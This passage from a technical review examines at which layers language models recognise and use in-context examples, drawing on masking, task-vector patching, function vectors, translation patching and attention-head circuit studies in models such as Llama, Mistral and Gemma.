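The researchers also looked for separate internal representations of the two steps. They took the state of the last token in 100 two-step prompts and averaged it at each layer. They then patched this average into prompts that contained only a query for one of the steps, with no demonstrations. If the average from the "Slow" task makes the model answer "cold" for "hot", it carries the antonym step in a usable form. Their measure of success, the subtask vector strength, is

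strength = (best patched accuracy − accuracy without examples) / (accuracy with examples − accuracy without examples),

where "best" means the highest accuracy at any layer. A strength of 1 means that the patch works as well as five demonstrations of the single step.

In Llama 3.1 8B, the average strength was 0.66 over the six tasks the researchers chose as representative, and over all 15 it comes to about 0.60. The other models' averages over the 15 tasks lie between 0.48 and 0.57. These averages hide large differences between the steps, as some of the results for Llama 3.1 8B show:

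| First step, then second step | Strength of first | Strength of second |
|---|---|---|
| Antonym, then capital letter | 0.92 | 0.24 |
| Country's capital, then lower case | 0.88 | 0.49 |
| Antonym, then Spanish | 0.91 | 0.45 |
| Landmark's country, then French | 0.93 | 0.02 |
| Last item of a list, then capital letter | 0.44 | 0.99 |
| Last item of a list, then country's capital | 0.44 | 0.98 |
| Last item of a list, then landmark's country | 0.03 | 0.94 |

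The researchers suggest that the type of step may matter, or that the second step may be too entangled with the result of the first to work alone. Neither suggestion explains why adding a capital letter scores 0.24 in one task and 0.99 in another. In the list tasks, a model that carried out the whole two-step task on the single word "France" would also answer "Paris", because a list of one country has that country as its last item. The model could therefore score highly on the second step in these tasks without representing it separately.

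The tasks that start with knowledge are better evidence. The full antonym task would turn "hot" into "Cold", and the full landmark task would give the country's name in French. If the scoring was strict about such differences, the patched state triggered only the first step. That state may come from a layer where the model had not yet picked up the second step, which would fit the X-shaped curves. But the strength records only the best accuracy, not the layer where it occurred, so it cannot show that the two steps become available at different depths. The effect also varies between models: the antonym step from the capital-letter task scored 0.92 in Llama 3.1 8B and 0.26 in Mistral.

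### Whether the model carries out the steps in order

A model might recognize two steps at different depths without carrying them out at different depths, so the researchers studied execution separately. They left the prompts intact and applied the model's output step to the last token's state at every layer, a method known as the logit lens. They scored each possible answer by the reciprocal of its rank among all tokens (1 for first place, 0.1 for tenth) and averaged the scores over 500 prompts.

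In the task that asks for capital cities in lower case, the ordinary spelling ("Paris") scored best in the middle layers of Llama 3.1 8B, and the final answer ("paris") overtook it a few layers later. The other tasks showed a similar shift. The model appears to carry out the two steps in sequence, but "Paris" is also the more common spelling, and that alone might make it rank higher before the answer is fully computed.

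Khandelwal and Pavlick used the same method on a different set of two-step tasks and found the handover from intermediate to final answer in only some of them. When Llama 3 3B gave the Spanish antonym of a word, the English antonym appeared first, which agrees with *Internal Chain-of-Thought*. When it gave the birth year of a film's director, the director's name never became readable. In 82% of individual cases, there was either a strong sign of the intermediate answer or almost none. Across tasks, intermediate answers tended to be missing where a single fixed shift in the model's vector space led from the input to the final answer (r² = 0.65). The model could be accurate whether or not the intermediate answer appeared.

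So a task that people would describe as two steps may be a single step for the model. If a model goes directly from films to years, it may have only one thing to recognize from the examples, and its masking curve should show no range of layers where directors' names appear. Khandelwal and Pavlick did not mask the examples, so they did not test this prediction.

### Instructions with several requirements

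The researchers acknowledge that the 15 tasks favor a clear result because their steps differ so much from each other. They therefore tried the mask on TRACE, a benchmark of complex instructions. A typical prompt asks for an introduction to Beijing and adds that the answer must be in JSON format and contain no opinions. The prompts include no worked examples. For each layer in turn, the researchers hid the added requirements from that layer and all later ones, while leaving the basic request visible. Another model, DeepSeek-V3, scored from 0 to 10 how well the answer met each requirement.

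The experiment used 69 prompts and Qwen2.5 7B Instruct, which has 28 layers. The score for output format rose sharply when the mask started between layers 17 and 20, a relative depth of 0.61 to 0.71. Scores for tone and required content rose more gradually.

This supports the idea that different parts of an instruction have different depths, though the sample is small and covers one model. The gradual curves are harder to interpret. The researchers suggest they reflect slower or more distributed learning, but part of the difference may come from what the grader measured, since an answer can be somewhat formal but usually either is valid JSON or isn't. Required content also resembles a query. If the answer must mention a certain building, the model needs the name when it reaches that sentence, so recognizing the type of request early would not be enough.

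### Freezing, scrambling and swapping the prompt

Ben-Artzy and Schwartz used Llama 2 7B, Mistral 7B and Yi 6B, and Llemma 7B for arithmetic because the other three were poor at it. All four models have 32 layers. The researchers' interventions changed the states of every token before the current one, including the query and the part of the answer already written, so they tested much more than access to the examples.

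To freeze the prompt at layer k, they copied the earlier tokens' states after that layer into all the layers above:

h(i, l) = h(i, k) for every earlier position i and every layer l > k.

The current token could still read these copies, so a harmless freeze shows only that the earlier tokens need no further processing.

Adding noise is harsher because it makes the original information at the earlier positions unavailable to the upper layers and also feeds them meaningless input. Ben-Artzy and Schwartz either shuffled the numbers within each state or replaced them with random ones of the same overall size, then let the model continue. Their other two interventions were swapping a single word's state for another word's and skipping attention entirely from a chosen layer up.

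| Task and model | Freezing harmless from about layer | Noise harmless from about layer |
|---|---|---|
| Capitals, all three models | 15 | 20–25 |
| SQuAD, Llama 2 | 18–20 | 25–27 |
| SQuAD, Yi | 25 | never fully |
| SQuAD, Mistral | 30 | never fully |
| Summaries, Llama 2 | 20 | never |
| Arithmetic, Llemma | 16 | 29 |

The capitals task had 194 questions of the form "What is the capital of Italy?", with a single example to make the model answer in one word. In SQuAD, the model answers a question with a passage from a given paragraph, and in the summary task it summarizes news articles. On summaries, Yi matched its normal score under every intervention in the top layers, while Mistral scored slightly below normal with freezing.

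For capitals and arithmetic, half the layers were enough to process the prompt. The clearest exception was Mistral on SQuAD, which needed updated states almost to the top, although Mistral has as many layers as Llama 2 and is about the same size. Its scores under noise stayed at chance until somewhere between layers 15 and 23, then improved sharply but did not return to normal. Task type alone does not predict the depth, because Llama 2 could do without further processing of the same paragraphs from about layer 20. In some cases, Llama 2 did slightly better with the states frozen.

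The swap gives the cleanest measurement because it replaces one natural state with another. Ben-Artzy and Schwartz took the question about Italy and replaced the state of "Italy" at one layer with the state of "France" from another prompt. Swapping in the lower part of the network made the models answer "Paris", but when the swap came at or after a certain layer, they still answered "Rome". Each of the three models had a clear switching point, and the swap had no effect in the top third of the layers.

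Ben-Artzy and Schwartz conclude that a model first gathers information from earlier tokens and then consolidates it at the current position. Their noise results also support the weaker claim that reading from earlier tokens matters less in the upper layers but may not end there. In two of the three models, noise lowered the SQuAD score at every layer where they applied it.

### Why skipping attention ruins arithmetic

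On capitals, SQuAD and summaries, skipping attention from some layer upward had roughly the same effect as shuffling the states. On single-digit sums such as "1+2+3=", it reduced Llemma to chance no matter which layer the skipping started from. Ben-Artzy and Schwartz suggest that every token in a sum is critical, so the model may have to use attention in all its layers. If so, there would be no layer at which the model finishes gathering information from the prompt in arithmetic.

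Mamidanna, Rai and colleagues (2025), in *All for One*, give a good reason to doubt this. They removed as much attention as they could from Llama 3 8B while it added three numbers between 0 and 100. In the first 15 of its 32 layers, they replaced each token's state with its average over many sums that had the same token in the same place, so no token received any information about the other numbers in the sum. In the next two layers, only the last token could attend to the others. In the remaining layers, it could attend only to itself and the special token that marks the start of the text. The restricted model still solved 99.5% of the sums that the full model solved.

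The two layers are the 16th and 17th, at a relative depth of 0.50 to 0.53. The logit lens showed the correct answer clearly only from around layer 24, so the model computed for about seven layers with numbers it had already collected. This roughly fits the idea of gathering information and then consolidating it. Mamidanna and colleagues could also remove 59 of the 64 attention heads in the two reading layers and keep 95.5% accuracy on these sums.

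The start token, which receives surplus attention from many heads, probably explains the conflict. Mamidanna and colleagues found that blocking access to it severely hurt performance, even though it holds no information about the sum. Skipping attention also blocks access to the start token, as well as each token's attention to itself, and Ben-Artzy and Schwartz removed the rescaling step before attention too. Their model may have failed because its later layers received unfamiliar input. This is an inference, because Llemma is a different model and may add differently. Repeating the skipping test on Llemma with the start token left visible would settle the question.

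Two layers of reading are not enough for all arithmetic. With this limit, Llama 3 8B solved only 31% of the subtract-then-add problems (A − B + C) that the full model got right, and the full model was itself poor at these. The older models Pythia and GPT-J needed seven or eight layers of reading and still failed on more than a third of the additions they solved without the restriction. When the same sum appeared in a short story about cookies or in a line of Python, the restricted Llama 3 almost never solved it. The procedure also prevented the lower layers from combining the words of the story, so this failure doesn't show that stories require late reading.

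### A general end of gathering information

These results on capitals and sums have little to do with recognizing a task from examples, since the question about Italy states its own task and "1+2+3=" needs no explanation. The models still went from depending heavily on the prompt to depending on it much less, often around the middle of the network. The plateau in the translation curves might be the same transition. If so, hiding the examples becomes harmless at about that depth because the model has finished collecting all the information it needs, not just information about the task.

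More recent work on prompts without demonstrations strengthens this interpretation. Haim and McNamee (2026), in *Emergent Causal–Geometric Dynamics Across Depth in Large Language Models*, had models complete calendar prompts such as "Two months from May is" with the right month, for all 144 combinations of twelve starting months and twelve intervals. At each layer, they shifted the starting month's state toward another month by adding the difference between the two months' average states. Separately, they shifted the last token's state toward a different answer. In Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5 7B, shifting the starting month's state mattered mainly in the first two thirds of the layers, and shifting the last token's state mattered mainly in the last third. The pattern was the same for days of the week and clock times.

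Csordás and colleagues erased the information at single tokens of an arithmetic prompt in Llama 3.1 8B, one layer at a time. All the tokens were about equally important until the middle of the network, and erasing them in the second half had minimal effect. They also looked for signs that harder problems use deeper layers, but neither the difficulty of a maths problem nor the number of facts that a question links together made any difference. This seems to conflict with *Internal Chain-of-Thought*, which found that the second step of a task came later than the first. Part of the conflict may come from what each study measured. Csordás and colleagues compared difficulty levels by how much a layer affects later tokens, which might miss a second step carried out at the answer position itself. The masking curves still suggest that models use the examples through more layers when a task has a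 second step, so the difference in measurement does not fully explain the conflict.

Sia, Mueller and Duh (2024) considered the general explanation in *Where does In-context Translation Happen in Large Language Models*, the first version of their masking study. If the models had finished with the whole input at the plateau, hiding the query from that layer upward should have been harmless too. It was harmful, because the models needed the query for many more layers than the examples. Hiding only the query leaves the start of the prompt visible, which avoids the problem with the start token. For translation, this result rules out a single layer at which the models finish taking in both the examples and the query.

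A looser version of the claim could still be true. Each part of the prompt may have its own last useful layer, depending on what the model needs it for. In translation, the examples might stop being useful at an earlier layer than the query only because the task stays constant while the relevant part of the source sentence changes. Task recognition would then be one case of a more general pattern.

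Tasks with one-word answers help to separate these possibilities because the model does not have to work through the query word by word. In Cheng and Zhang's simple word tasks, replacing the demonstrations had lost most of its effect by layer 12, while adding noise to the query still did serious damage at layer 14. The query seems to have mattered for longer here too, but only by a few layers, and even that small gap is uncertain because the two interventions were different. The looser version predicts this pattern of a large gap in translation and a small one for single words.

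The two-step tasks support the same conclusion, because the depth differs even between parts of the same example. The capital letter in "Bad" and the meaning of the word reach the model through the same token, yet the model can lose access to one earlier than to the other. A more direct test would use a translation prompt that contains both a task and a fact the model needs. For instance, one example could set the French term for a machine part that the query also mentions. If the model still wrote French after losing access to the examples at layer 16, but got the term wrong, the plateau would be specific to the task. If the French and the correct term both survived the mask from the same layer, the general explanation would be better.

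## Moving internal states between prompts: at which layer a task can be transplanted

Masking can show that a model no longer needs its examples, but not where the model holds the task from then on. Patching tests whether the state at one position is enough to carry the task into another prompt. Repeating the test at every layer gives another curve against depth, which rises and then falls. Its peak is easy to mistake for the layer where recognition ends.

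### How to make and test a task vector

Hendel and colleagues used prompts such as "Apple → Red, Lime → Green, Corn →", which the model should continue with "Yellow". They asked whether the computation splits into two parts, one that turns the demonstrations S into a vector θ and one that applies θ to the query x:

output = f(x; θ), with θ = A(S).

Nothing in the transformer forces this split. Every layer at the final arrow can attend to both the demonstrations and the query, so the arrow's state may mix the task with "Corn" from the start. The upper layers may also go back to the demonstrations while they compute the answer. The procedure rules out both:

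1. Run the model on the demonstrations followed by a dummy query, such as "Plum →".
2. Save the state of the final arrow after layer L. This is θ, and it contains nothing about "Corn" because "Corn" was not in the prompt.
3. Start a second run on a prompt that consists only of "Corn →".
4. After layer L, replace the arrow's state with θ and let the remaining layers finish.

If the model now answers "Yellow", it took the task from θ and the word from the second prompt. Hendel and colleagues also tried blocking attention to the query in the first run instead of using a dummy query, but this worked poorly.

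This test is stricter than layer-from context masking, which lets the query tokens keep the information they got from the demonstrations in the lower layers. In the patched run, no examples come before "Corn", so the model has to get the whole task from the one transplanted state.

The study covered 18 tasks with one-token answers, including shifting letters, inflecting verbs, translating words and recalling facts. The seven models came from the LLaMA, GPT-J and Pythia families and had 2.8 to 30 billion parameters. For each model, Hendel and colleagues tried every L on a development set to find the best. The patched runs kept about 80 to 90% of normal accuracy, while the models reached only 10 to 20% with neither examples nor a patch.

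These averages hide some weak results for translation. The table gives the share of correct answers for two of the models:

| Model | Task | No examples | Patched | With examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B | English to French | 0.04 | 0.78 | 0.88 |
| LLaMA 7B | French to English | 0.15 | 0.66 | 0.70 |
| Pythia 2.8B | English to French | 0.16 | 0.28 | 0.60 |
| Pythia 2.8B | French to English | 0.10 | 0.64 | 0.82 |

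In the small Pythia model, patching recovered less than half of normal accuracy for translation into French, but most of it for translation into English. The pattern was the same for Spanish. This fits the plateaus at earlier layers that Sia and colleagues found for translation into English, although LLaMA 7B shows no such gap here.

Hendel and colleagues then tested whether the model would follow the vector when it conflicted with real examples. They gave the model demonstrations of one task, left them visible at every layer, and patched in the vector for another task at the final arrow. With examples of "next letter" and a vector for capitalization, the model wrote the capital letter 77% of the time. With examples that pick the last item of a list and a vector for the first item, it picked the first item 78% of the time. With examples of the past tense and a vector for the "-ing" form,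 it wrote the "-ing" form 95% of the time.

The upper layers could still read the original examples but mostly did not restore the original task, which masking could not have shown. The evidence is limited to three pairs of simple tasks, and in two of those pairs more than a fifth of the answers did not follow the vector. Hendel and colleagues suggest that the visible examples may account for some of these answers.

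### Why accuracy rises and then falls

When L is low, the patch fails because information about the task has not yet reached the arrow from the demonstrations. When L is high, θ should contain the task, but the patch overwrites whatever information about "Corn" had reached the arrow, and too few layers remain above L to retrieve the word again and apply the task to it. A θ from a very late layer may even contain the answer for the dummy query, in which case the model would give the color of a plum.

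A simple way to write this is

accuracy(L) ≈ r(L) × e(L),

where r(L) is how completely the state has formed the task by layer L, and e(L) is how well the layers above L can still apply it. The first factor rises with L and the second falls. These invented numbers show what the product does:

| Layer L | 8 | 10 | 12 | 14 | 16 | 18 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task formed, r | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.85 | 0.95 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
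| Task still applicable, e | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.85 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.05 |
| Accuracy | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.57 | 0.72 | 0.57 | 0.30 | 0.05 |

Accuracy is highest at layer 14, although the task is not fully formed until layer 18. In general, the product of r and e peaks where the proportional gain in r equals the proportional loss in e. If e is already falling at the peak, r must still be rising, so the peak comes before the task is complete. If e stays flat for a while after the task is complete, the curve has a plateau, and its highest point can fall anywhere on it. In both cases, we cannot determine the completion depth from the best layer for patching.

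The LLaMA models peaked at a similar layer number although they have 32, 40 and 60 layers. This does not establish that forming a task takes a fixed number of layers regardless of the model's depth, because the peak also depends on e. The curve also doesn't seem to fall simply because the model runs out of layers, since the largest model has 28 more than the smallest and still peaks at about the same point. More likely, particular layers read the query and apply the task, and a patch above those layers comes too late however many others remain.

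The gradual rise of r is plausible because a state can represent a task to a degree. Xiong, Cai and colleagues (2024), in *Everything Everywhere All at Once*, gave Llama 3 8B prompts that mixed examples of different tasks, such as translating numbers into German and into Italian. The resulting task vectors lay between those of the pure tasks, roughly in proportion to the mixture. When they patched in a weighted average of two pure vectors,

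v = λ · v₁ + (1 − λ) · v₂,

the model gave substantial probability to both answers, and the balance shifted with λ. The blends also raised the probability of irrelevant answers, more than mixed examples did, so averaging does not fully reproduce what the model does with a mixed prompt.

### Adding the same vector at every layer

In Hendel and colleagues' sweep, changing L changes both the vector and the place where it goes in. Todd, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, varied only the place. They built one function vector per task by summing the average outputs of a few selected attention heads at the end of prompts with ten examples. They then added this vector v to the last token of a prompt without examples, after a chosen layer l:

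h′(l) = h(l) + v.

Adding the vector also preserves the query information already at the last token, so the resulting curve depends mainly on whether the layers above can still use the task, which is close to e(L) in the earlier formula.

The effect was strongest in the early and middle layers and fell sharply to almost nothing in the late ones. The drop came at around layers 20 to 25 in the 40-layer Llama 2 13B (relative depth 0.50 to 0.63) and after layer 48 in the 80-layer Llama 2 70B (about 0.60). Since the vector was the same at every layer, neither a half-formed task nor a leftover dummy answer can explain the drop.

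Todd and colleagues take the vector's failure near the top of the model as evidence that it has to trigger computations in the middle layers. If it worked by directly making certain output words more likely, it should work just as well near the top, because the residual stream would carry it unchanged to the output. The cutoff moves with the depth of the model, unlike the peak in Hendel and colleagues' curves, but the two are different quantities and come from different models.

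Adding the vector about a third of the way up the model raised GPT-J's accuracy on six tasks from 5.5% to 57.5%, and Llama 2 70B's from 8.2% to 83.8%. These figures include only queries that the model answers correctly with ten examples, so they measure how much of its ability the vector recovers. Adding the average of the whole final state, rather than of selected heads, raised GPT-J's accuracy only to 9.5%. Hendel and colleagues' result for the same model was far higher, but they replaced the state instead of adding to it and chose the layer based on accuracy.

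The chosen heads belong to different layers, so adding all their outputs at one layer may be unnatural. Todd and colleagues therefore also added each head's output at its own layer. This worked about as well on most tasks, but worse on English–French translation and better on the past-tense task.

The curves also differ between tasks. In GPT-J, tasks that copy an item from the prompt, such as choosing the fruit from a list, gave fairly flat curves, many of them with a peak in the middle layers. In Llama 2 13B, inserting the vector at earlier layers worked better for the same kind of task. The vector had little effect at any layer of GPT-J on naming synonyms or judging sentiment. At layer 9 of 28, GPT-J reached 83% on capital cities, 45% on English–French and 20% on the past tense. Hendel and colleagues report a peak averaged over 18 tasks, which need not be the best layer for any of them.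 For two-step tasks, a best layer may not have a clear meaning, since a patched state can trigger one step without the other.

### The output language and the word to translate

In translation, the output language and the meaning of the word might also reach the prompt's last token at different layers. Dumas, Wendler and colleagues (2024), in *Separating Tongue from Thought*, looked for these layers in Llama 2 7B, using prompts with five word pairs, each in the form `Deutsch: "Dorf" - Italiano: "villaggio"`. One prompt asked for the German word for "book" in Italian, and another asked for the French word for "lemon" in Chinese. Both prompts ended with the quotation mark that opens the answer. They copied the state of this last token from the first prompt into the second, at a single layer each time, and made no other change to the second prompt.

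| Layer of the patch (0–31) | Most likely answer |
|---|---|
| 0–11 | "lemon" in Chinese |
| 12–16 | "lemon" in Italian |
| 17–31 | "book" in Italian |

The results are averages over 200 pairs of prompts, and the second boundary is approximate because one passage in the paper places it at layer 16. From layer 12 onward (relative depth 0.38), the patched state determined the output language. Later layers could still attend to five French–Chinese examples, but the model no longer returned to Chinese, so the switch is better evidence of when recognition ends than the peak of a task-vector curve.

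Between layers 12 and 16, the patched state specified Italian but not yet "book", so the model still took the word from the second prompt. From about layer 17, the state also specified the word. This is direct evidence for one cause of the fall in Hendel and colleagues' curve, because a state taken from these later layers carries the answer to its original query into the new prompt.

The absence of any effect up to layer 11 is harder to interpret. Dumas and colleagues repeated the experiment with source prompts of the same format that paired unrelated words in random languages. Patching from these prompts also did no damage up to layer 11, and the researchers concluded that the last token holds no translation-specific information in those layers. But the token could hold such information without patching doing any damage, because later layers might retrieve it again from the examples still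 in the prompt.

When they used a source prompt with no context, only a label and a quotation mark, accuracy began to drop from layer 4. They suggest that from that layer on, the quotation mark's state encodes that a translated word comes next. So the format of the answer may reach the last token at around layer 4, the language by layer 12 and the meaning from about layer 16.

The prompts name the languages, and "Italiano:" stands directly before the last token of the first prompt. The model could read the output language from that label without inferring anything from the examples, which weakens the design as a test of task recognition. Layer 12 is therefore the depth at which the output language is determined at the last token, whether it came from the label or the examples. Sia and colleagues used "Q:" and "A:" to avoid this problem.

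The order is also less clear in Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B and Qwen 1.5 7B. The phase with the old word in the new language was weaker in these models, which suggests that the layers that determine language and meaning overlap. Dumas and colleagues also mention that Fierro and others, in parallel work, found the opposite order when models recall facts in several languages.

To move the meaning without the language, they instead patched the last token of the word to be translated, replacing its state at layer j and every layer above. For j up to 15, Llama 2 wrote "book" in Chinese. Patching from later layers didn't work, because the prompt's last token had already received the necessary information from the word. The language was settled at layer 12, so the model used the query for only about four more layers. That fits the small gap in layers between context and query in other tasks with one-word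 answers.

The same patch allowed them to test whether a word's meaning is separate from its language. Suppose the state for a word is the sum of a concept part and a language part. Averaging the states for "book" in k languages then gives

mean = z(concept) + (1/k) · Σ z(language i),

which still contains the whole concept. If meaning and language were inseparable, the average should be a muddle. In fact, the average over five language pairs made the correct Chinese word more likely than a single state did. Averaging over different examples within one language pair gave no such gain. The meaning therefore seems to be largely independent of the language, and a single layer for "recognizing translation" may combine events that happen at different depths.

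### Replacing the examples instead of the final token

An experimenter can also patch the other end of the transfer, the examples themselves. Cheng and Zhang did this by replacing the states of all the demonstration tokens in a 28-layer Llama model. For their main pair of tasks, they took states from prompts that put words in capitals and moved them into prompts that repeat a word. The table shows how often the model then wrote capitals:

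| Layer of the replacement | 0 | 4 | 8 | 10 | 12 | 14 | 16 | 20 | 24 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Switched to capitals (%) | 5 | 15 | 96 | 60 | 30 | 18 | 10 | 8 | 5 |

Layers 0 and 4 did much worse than layer 8, so the best layer was not the shallowest one tested. The exact figures may not be reliable, because the caption gives ten trials for every layer except layer 8, and ten trials cannot produce a rate of 15% or 18%.

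The low scores in the first layers probably come from the method. Cheng and Zhang averaged the states at each position over ten prompts with different words and copied the averages. In the lowest layers, a state mostly represents its own word, so an average over ten different words doesn't represent any particular one. Copying unaveraged states there would in effect have replaced the text of the examples, and the model should have switched tasks almost every time. The rise from layer 4 to layer 8 therefore shows where the states begin to share information that averaging preserves, and only the fall after layer 8 shows where the rest of the prompt stops depending on the examples.

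Most of the effect came from the examples' answers. Replacing only those switched the task in 94% of trials, while replacing only the inputs never did. Replacing ten of the roughly 19 answer tokens worked 10% of the time on average across three pairs of tasks. Cheng and Zhang conclude that the task is spread across all the answers and that each contributes necessary information. But the model may have followed the answers they didn't replace, which still illustrated the original task. Adding noise to the last demonstration token did no harm, which also suggests that the examples duplicate each other's information.

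Most other pairs of tasks rarely switched. Cheng and Zhang's average of 16.7% may be too high, because the entries in their full table average about 12%. Small differences in format could prevent a switch. States from prompts that capitalize a word had no effect in prompts that capitalize it and add a period. Some of the successes are also doubtful. In every trial, capitalization "transferred" to prompts that double a number, but capitalizing a number doesn't change it, so a model that copied its input would have passed.

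Patching a single token failed to switch the task, whether it was the last demonstration token, the separator or the first query token. Hendel and colleagues instead put their vectors at the final token, where the model produces its answer. This difference in position is a simpler explanation for the success of earlier studies than Cheng and Zhang's, which is that averaging over prompts captures distributed information. Averaging cannot be the reason, because Cheng and Zhang averaged their own single-position states over ten prompts and still failed.

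### Bracketing the transfer

Together, the two kinds of patch show in which layers the model moves the task from the examples to the final "A:". Suppose this happens in layers 9 to 14 of the French prompt. Replacing the examples' states with those from a German prompt after layer 8 should make the answer German, because the task has not yet reached the "A:". The same replacement should have less effect after each further layer and none after layer 14. Replacing the state of the "A:" instead should have no lasting effect after layer 8, but its effect should grow over the following layers and make the answer German after layer 14.

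The bracket could span more layers than the transfer to the final token takes. If the information moves first to the query tokens and only later to the final token of the "A:", the examples will lose their influence before the final token gains any. At the layers in between, patching the examples would no longer have an effect, and patching the final token would not yet work.

Zheng, Ma and colleagues (2024) tried both patches in the same model, LLaMA 7B, in *Distributed Rule Vectors is A Key Mechanism*. Much as Hendel and colleagues had done, they moved the state of the final arrow into a prompt without examples, using the task of naming a country's capital. With vectors made from three or more examples, the model did about as well as with the real examples. This patch worked best in the layers where the correct answer first became readable, which they represent with layer 14.

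Zheng and colleagues also moved the states of the examples' answers into a prompt with different countries and random answers. This worked best at earlier layers than the patch at the final arrow did, as expected from the bracketing argument. They give no layer number for either peak, so their result supports the order but does not measure the width of the interval.

The other studies indicate roughly where the interval lies. In Cheng and Zhang's main pair, the examples lost most of their influence between layers 8 and 16 of 28, or relative depths of 0.29 and 0.57. In Dumas and colleagues' experiment, the last token had a settled output language at 0.38. The plateaus that Sia and colleagues found for the Llama models began at 0.41 to 0.56. These figures are reasonably consistent, but they come from different models and tasks. Running both patches and the mask on the same translation prompts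 would show whether the three methods agree.

For some tasks the bracket may have no upper end, because no single state at the final token ever represents the task. Zheng and colleagues tested this with rules that one example cannot establish, such as answering 1 for strings longer than five characters and 0 for shorter ones. On strings made only of the letters a and b, LLaMA 7B was right 78% of the time with normal examples, while guessing would give 50%. Patching at the final arrow gave 57%, or 61% when they averaged the state over many prompts. Patching at the examples' answers gave 66%.

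For a rule about single digits, patching the averaged final state did slightly better than patching the answers, at 62% against 60%, although they write that patching the answers always worked better. Both kinds of final-token patch were still close to chance on most of these rules. When the model has to learn a boundary from many examples, it seems to combine information from all of them without first compressing the rule into one state that works on its own.

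## Tracing the attention heads that carry task information

Circuit tracing cuts one route at a time, such as the route from the answer in the first example to the answer in the second, whereas masking cuts every route out of the examples at once. It can show how information reaches a position, while patching shows only what the position holds. If the model still does the task after a route is cut, that route was not necessary. Repeating this leaves a small set of routes that is enough for the task. Researchers can then look for the attention heads that carry information along each route and the layers those heads are in.

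### Cutting a single route

In *Contextualize-then-Aggregate*, Bakalova, Veitsman and colleagues (2025) traced five tasks in Gemma-2 2B, a Google model with 26 layers. The tasks were copying a word, capitalizing a word, putting a verb in the past tense, naming a country's capital and naming an athlete's sport. Each prompt listed pairs, such as "Georgia" and "Tbilisi", with a tab between the two items and a line break after each pair. The last line held only the query and a tab. The model answers after this final tab, which serves the same purpose as the last "A:" in the French prompt.

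To cut the route from position A to position B, the researchers first ran the model on a corrupted prompt, with random words in place of every input and answer. They then let B attend to the keys and values that A had in the corrupted run, while every other position still received the real ones. In the notation used earlier, the attention result at B is

Σ over j ≤ B of a(B, j) · v(j), with k(A) and v(A) from the corrupted run.

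They made this replacement in all layers and heads at once, so the result shows which positions must exchange information but not at what depth. The replacement also disturbs the model less than masking, because B can still attend to A and the corrupted prompt keeps its tabs and line breaks, so B loses only the content of the words.

### The simple route and the links between examples

In the simplest account of in-context learning, each answer position takes in its own input, and the final tab then collects from all the answers and from the query. The examples exchange nothing with each other. Bakalova and colleagues cut every other route and measured how often the model was still right. These are the results with ten examples, in percent:

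| Task | Full model, 2B | Simple route, 2B | With chosen links, 2B | Simple route, 9B | Simple route, 27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copying | 100 | 96 | none needed | 100 | 99 |
| Past tense | 99 | 93 | 94 | 84 | 88 |
| Athlete's sport | 91 | 80 | 87 | 85 | 86 |
| Country's capital | 88 | 41 | 80 | 78 | 80 |
| Capitalization | 99 | 55 | 97 | 16 | 34 |

In the 2B model, the simple route kept at least 85% of the full accuracy on three tasks but less than 60% on capitals and capitalization. Adding links between examples closed most of the gap and brought every task to at least 90% of the full accuracy. For capitalization, each answer had to be able to attend to all the earlier answers. The other tasks that needed links only required each input to attend to the previous input and each answer to attend to the previous answer.

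The same routes also kept at least 90% of the accuracy in the 9B and 27B models. But the links made little difference to the capitals task in these larger models, where the simple route alone kept 87% and 90% of the full accuracy. The simple route still failed badly only on capitalization.

The routes are also less complete with fewer examples. With five examples, the 2B model's chosen routes kept about 78% of the full accuracy on capitals and 81% on the past tense. Each figure comes from 100 test prompts, so differences of a few points mean little.

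### What passes along each route

Bakalova and colleagues next replaced the examples more selectively. When the final tab read other correct pairs of countries and capitals, accuracy stayed the same, so this route carries the task rather than the particular words. When it read wrongly matched pairs, such as "Canada" with "Beijing", the model failed on four of the five tasks. The exception was naming an athlete's sport, where the model kept over 90% of its accuracy. For that task, the model seems to need only the information that the inputs are athletes and the answers are sports, which is recognition in Pan and colleagues' narrow sense. For the other four tasks, the final tab also uses how inputs and answers are paired, even though the model learned these tasks in training.

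The links between examples mostly carry information about the type of the inputs or answers, and sometimes about the task. Without these links, the model copied the query more often.

The final tab does not seem to attend more to examples that resemble the query. Accuracy hardly changed when Bakalova and colleagues replaced the keys or the query vectors on this route with those from other prompts for the same task. Some heads found in classification do seem to attend more to similar examples.

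The links matter more when the examples are ambiguous. English verbs such as "put" and "spread" have the same form in the present and the past, so a pair like "put, put" could also be an example of copying. When seven of the ten pairs were ambiguous in this way, the full model was right 95% of the time and the simple route 56%. Adding links between neighboring examples raised the simple route's accuracy to 68%. Reaching 90% required a larger set of links, some through the tabs.

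Clear examples apparently signal the past tense more strongly when ambiguous ones are present. Bakalova and colleagues tested prompts with three clear examples and seven ambiguous ones. They replaced what the final tab read from the ambiguous examples with states from prompts in which every example was clear, or every example was ambiguous. Accuracy did not fall, which suggests that the clear examples don't correct the ambiguous ones. But when they replaced what the final tab read from the clear examples with states from an all-clear prompt, accuracy fell from 90% to 46%.

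Part of task recognition therefore happens among the examples, before the final position reads them, and masking curves miss that part.

### Where the reading happens

To find the depth of each step, Bakalova and colleagues estimated the importance of every head h at every position in prompts with three examples:

importance(h) = average of | (real output − corrupted output) · gradient of the loss with respect to the output |.

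They removed the lowest-scoring 20% of heads, recomputed the scores, and repeated this until the loss more than doubled or accuracy dropped by more than 10%. They then pruned the connections between positions in a similar way.

The remaining connections between examples are in the lower half of the model, while most of the connections that carry information from the examples to the final tab are in the middle and upper layers.

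For each task, the researchers also listed the ten heads that contribute most to a function vector. Of the 50 entries, 44 are heads in layers 12 to 17, roughly half to two thirds of the way up the model. Five heads appear on all five lists: one each in layers 12, 13 and 15, and two in layer 14. For these simple tasks, the depth seems to depend more on the model than on the task.

The remaining six heads are in layers 6, 19, 20, 23 and 24. Four of the heads at layer 19 or above read directly from the examples, and three of those read only the last example's answer. This may be enough if the last example already carries information from the earlier ones.

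A function-vector head can carry task information without attending to the examples. In three of the tasks, the layer 15 head that appears on every list draws only on the final tab, so it probably passes on information that other heads have collected. The depth of function-vector heads is therefore only a rough guide to where a model stops taking information from the examples.

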